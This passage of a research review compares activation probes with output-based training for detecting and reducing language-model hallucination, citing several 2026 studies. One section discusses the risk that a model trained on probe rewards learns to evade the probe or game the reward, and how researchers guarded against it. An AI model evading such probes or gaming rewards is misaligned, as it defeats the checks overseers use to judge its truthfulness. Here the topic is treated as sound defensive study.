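3. Each token received the label of the detail it belonged to, and the probe learned to predict these labels from the activations.

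A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also rejected about 16% of the correct details it examined.

They trained a linear probe and a stronger version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added throughout the model. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

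| Test | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematical questions, so these results are good evidence of transfer. But the gap on long answers may exaggerate the probes' advantage. To apply semantic entropy to long answers, the researchers cut the text just before each detail and sampled ten continuations. The continuations can differ even when the model knows the facts, because many true things could come next. On short answers the gap was smaller, and for Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92). The trivia test also left out questions that a model answered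 correctly only some of the time, which makes every method look better.

A fairer comparison would test probes against a method that learns from the same labels. Obeso and colleagues first asked each model whether a given sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. The models' judgments had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer this question correctly, using the labels that had trained the probes, and performance barely improved.

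This is the best evidence that reading activations can reveal more than asking the model. It isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuned models had to answer "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. They also learned from one label per sentence, while the probes learned from one per token. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a better training set or written reasoning might help.

They also found that a probe trained on one model detected hallucinations in other models' text almost as well as in that model's own text, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. In these tests, the detecting model processed only the finished text, without the writing model's activations, so much of the signal must come from the text and the detecting model's own knowledge. This complicates the idea that the writing model holds a private record of its errors. It also means someone could use an open model to check a commercial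 model whose internals are closed.

Detecting hallucinations is useful only if the system can act on it without losing too many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer and replaced it with an abstention whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% of SimpleQA questions and got 28% of its attempts right. With the probe, it attempted 19% and got 50% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% and correct answers from 21% to 10%.

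Across the five models Obeso and colleagues tested, the probes removed 80–87% of the wrong answers and 46–71% of the correct ones, a loss they consider too high for practical use. In the TruthRL experiment, rewarding Qwen2.5 7B for abstaining cut its errors by 82% and its correct answers by 35%, without a probe. The models and questions differ, so this is only weak evidence that training on answers loses fewer correct answers for a similar cut in errors, but it does not support the claim that probes are necessary.

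### Using a probe's reading as the reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train a model, Gemma 3 12B, to correct or withdraw its false claims. All of them worked at Goodfire, a company that sells a platform for building models with the help of interpretability. The method works as follows:

1. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked almost 5 million details in them against the web, each one twice, and found 23% unsupported.
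2. The researchers trained one probe to find such details in a text and another to predict Gemini's verdict on them.
3. When the second probe rates a detail as at least 70% likely to be false, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, correct or retract it.
4. Two further probes, which learned from Gemini's grades of earlier attempts, score the correction or retraction. Training rewards the model with that score, provided the text is also readable and specific.

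The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucination. The table breaks this down, using averages over three training runs. In the last two rows, the system inserts each correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues from there.

| Set-up | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no probes while writing | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with repairs inserted, counting every false claim it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
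| The same, after subtracting the claims it repaired | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone thus removed only a tenth of the false claims. The rest of the reduction requires probes that run whenever someone uses the model, but much of it doesn't require the training. Goodfire's own web page on the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections into its output led it to write 24.9% fewer false claims, apparently because a model writes more carefully after a correction and doesn't build on the earlier mistake.

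The trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as Gemma before training, so it didn't reduce its errors by claiming less, the way a model that abstains more would. With repairs inserted, it made about 59. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

As a side effect, the training made the model more likely to abandon true claims. When the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept it 29–44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because the reward gave nothing for keeping a claim. The trained model abandoned a true claim this way about once per answer, and the 58% figure already counts these cases as errors. In about 3% of answers, the repairs disrupted the text. For example, the model correctly fixed a detail about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne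 Lumber Co. v. United States*, then retracted the case itself and kept interrupting its own account of it.

### What the rewards were compared with

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that having Gemini check every attempt with a web search would have cost at least $344,000, or about 90 times as much.

That comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data for the probes. At the same price of $35 per thousand searches, it would cost roughly $58,000 to check 5 million details twice in batches of ten and to grade some 660,000 attempted repairs. With that cost included, the saving for this one run is between fivefold and sixfold, and it would grow if the developer reused the probes.

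The researchers also tried methods that rely on text. They fine-tuned one Gemma model on the repairs that had trained the reward probes. Its hallucination fell by 39% with the detection probes running and repairs inserted, but without the probes it made as many false claims as before fine-tuning. They also had the original Gemma write 256 attempts to repair each detected error, then used either the probes or Gemma's own ratings to pick the best. The repairs picked using the probes dealt with the error properly in about 34% of cases, compared with about 22% for those picked using Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it hallucinate more.

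These are weak baselines because Gemma rated its own work without a search tool or training on Gemini's labels. A stronger baseline would be a separate model that reads only the text, is trained on the same labels and supplies the reward. Like the probes, it would avoid a web search for every attempt. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that probes judge repairs better than Gemma does unaided, but it doesn't show that a useful reward has to come from activations.

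The same Gemini-based system produced the training labels and the final measurements, although the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. No independent team seems to have replicated the result yet.

### Whether the signal survives training

Training a model on a probe's scores could ruin the probe. The model might learn to make the same errors without the pattern the probe detects, leaving the developer with neither a more truthful model nor a working probe. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* states the general worry that training a model to satisfy an internal reading eventually makes that reading less reliable.

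Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by having an unmodified copy of Gemma process the trained model's text and running the probes on that copy's activations. The trained model couldn't raise its reward by disguising its own activations, because the probes never read them during training. It could still have learned to write inaccurate text that scored well on the probes, but Gemini's grades suggest that it mostly didn't. The share of detected errors that the model repaired properly on a single attempt rose from 17% before training to 52% after.

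Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes worked on the trained model's own activations. When they used the probes to choose among 32 attempted repairs, the chosen repair succeeded about 55% of the time, whether the probes read the trained model or the unmodified copy. The detection probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. This is encouraging, but the training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers accept that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

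An internal reading can also be a poor target even if the model never learns to disguise it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes features inside a robot-control model that were associated with success, but choosing actions that scored higher on those features did not make the robot succeed more often. Although robot control is very different from factual recall, the result shows that a signal can be associated with success without being worth maximising.

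Training only on answers doesn't directly reward a model for evading a probe, so a developer can still use the probe afterwards as a separate check.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

The closest comparison of the two approaches concerns stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3 14B's activations between its reasoning and its answer to predict whether the answer would be right. They then replaced the stated confidence in each of the model's responses to trivia questions with the probe's score, and fine-tuned a model on the altered text. The fine-tuned model states its confidence in words and doesn't need the probe.

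For comparison, they also made versions without reading activations. One took its confidence labels from the share of the model's sampled answers that were right, and another from how often the samples agreed. A third, ConfTuner, trains the stated number directly with a Brier penalty. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUROC, on three sets of factual questions that none of the models had trained on.

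| Source of the training signal | Starting model | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Post-trained | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | Base | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | Base | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Brier penalty (ConfTuner) | Post-trained | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe score for each answer | Post-trained | 0.135 | 0.774 |
| Probe score for each answer | Base | 0.113 | 0.783 |
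| Average probe score for each question | Base | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The probe's scores were much better labels than the share of right answers, even though that share more accurately estimated how often the model would be right. Xi and colleagues suggest that the scores worked better because a model can more easily learn a number derived from its own activations, whereas the share of right answers includes variation that the activations don't reflect.

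Yet ConfTuner, which used only answers and their correctness, separated right answers from wrong ones best. The probe method had a smaller gap partly because it started from the base model. When both methods started from the post-trained model, ConfTuner's gap was slightly smaller. However, ConfTuner's final confidence often contradicted the confidence stated in its reasoning. When a response stated both, they differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe method. The researchers also ran ConfTuner only once and on one model, so its lead is tentative.

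No approach fixed consistent mistakes. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Qwen sometimes picked the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average confidence in those answers was 0.67, and the model trained on the probe's scores didn't detect the errors either.

### What internal readings add

Every probe in these hallucination studies was trained on truth labels from outside the model. Claude and Gemini labeled claims by checking them against the web, and the trivia sets came with answer keys. The probes therefore learn the grader's mistakes, just as a model rewarded by the same grader would.

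The clear advantages of internal readings are speed and low compute use. Once trained, a probe can score each claim as the model writes it, without waiting for a web check.

Probes can also warn of hallucination before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues consider this the main advantage of probes, since a score based on an answer's probability requires an answer. But the early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for their best model, Qwen2.5 7B. Only two of seven models had a significantly stronger signal before the answer than a few tokens into it. Output training can act equally early, since a model trained to abstain also has to decide whether to abstain before it commits to an answer.

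The evidence on transfer is more favourable. It includes the medical results of Obeso and colleagues and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which tested a probe on an 8-billion-weight model that predicts future events. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. On questions from a sports news source outside the training data, the gaps were 0.064 and 0.178.

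Whether activations contain information that outputs lack seems to depend on the task. Roy and colleagues found that the answer's probability detected errors better than their probes did in all five models with at least 410 million weights. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.75 from the output and 0.67 from the probe. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 27B on questions with answer options, where confidence derived from the output scored 0.62 and a probe scored 0.59. Roy and colleagues trained each probe on a few hundred short answers, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled samples, most of them long. Probes therefore look most valuable for long answers when a developer can afford many labels.

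### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared output training with internal readings on the same base model while both systems answered the same share of questions. Holding that share equal matters because, as Huang explains, the share of all questions a model gets wrong is the share it answers multiplied by its error rate on those answers. A system that answers half the questions and gets 20% of its answers wrong is wrong on 10% of all questions. One that answers 80% and gets 15% of its answers wrong is wrong on 12% of all questions, so the first system looks safer overall only because it answers fewer questions.

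Xi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they trained the same model on both kinds of signal, but they mainly report confidence rather than the errors that remain after the model abstains. Obeso and colleagues measured errors and abstentions but didn't train a comparison model to abstain. Prasad and colleagues kept the detection probes running even for the model they fine-tuned on text.

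A decisive test would use two copies of one model and one set of labelled questions. Researchers would train one copy by rewarding correct answers and honest abstention. They would leave the other copy's weights unchanged and make it abstain when a probe of its activations, trained on the same labels, flagged its answer as false. They would set the thresholds so that both copies answered the same share of new questions, then count each copy's false answers. Fitting a probe to the copy trained on rewards would show whether its activations still revealed errors that the training had failed to prevent.
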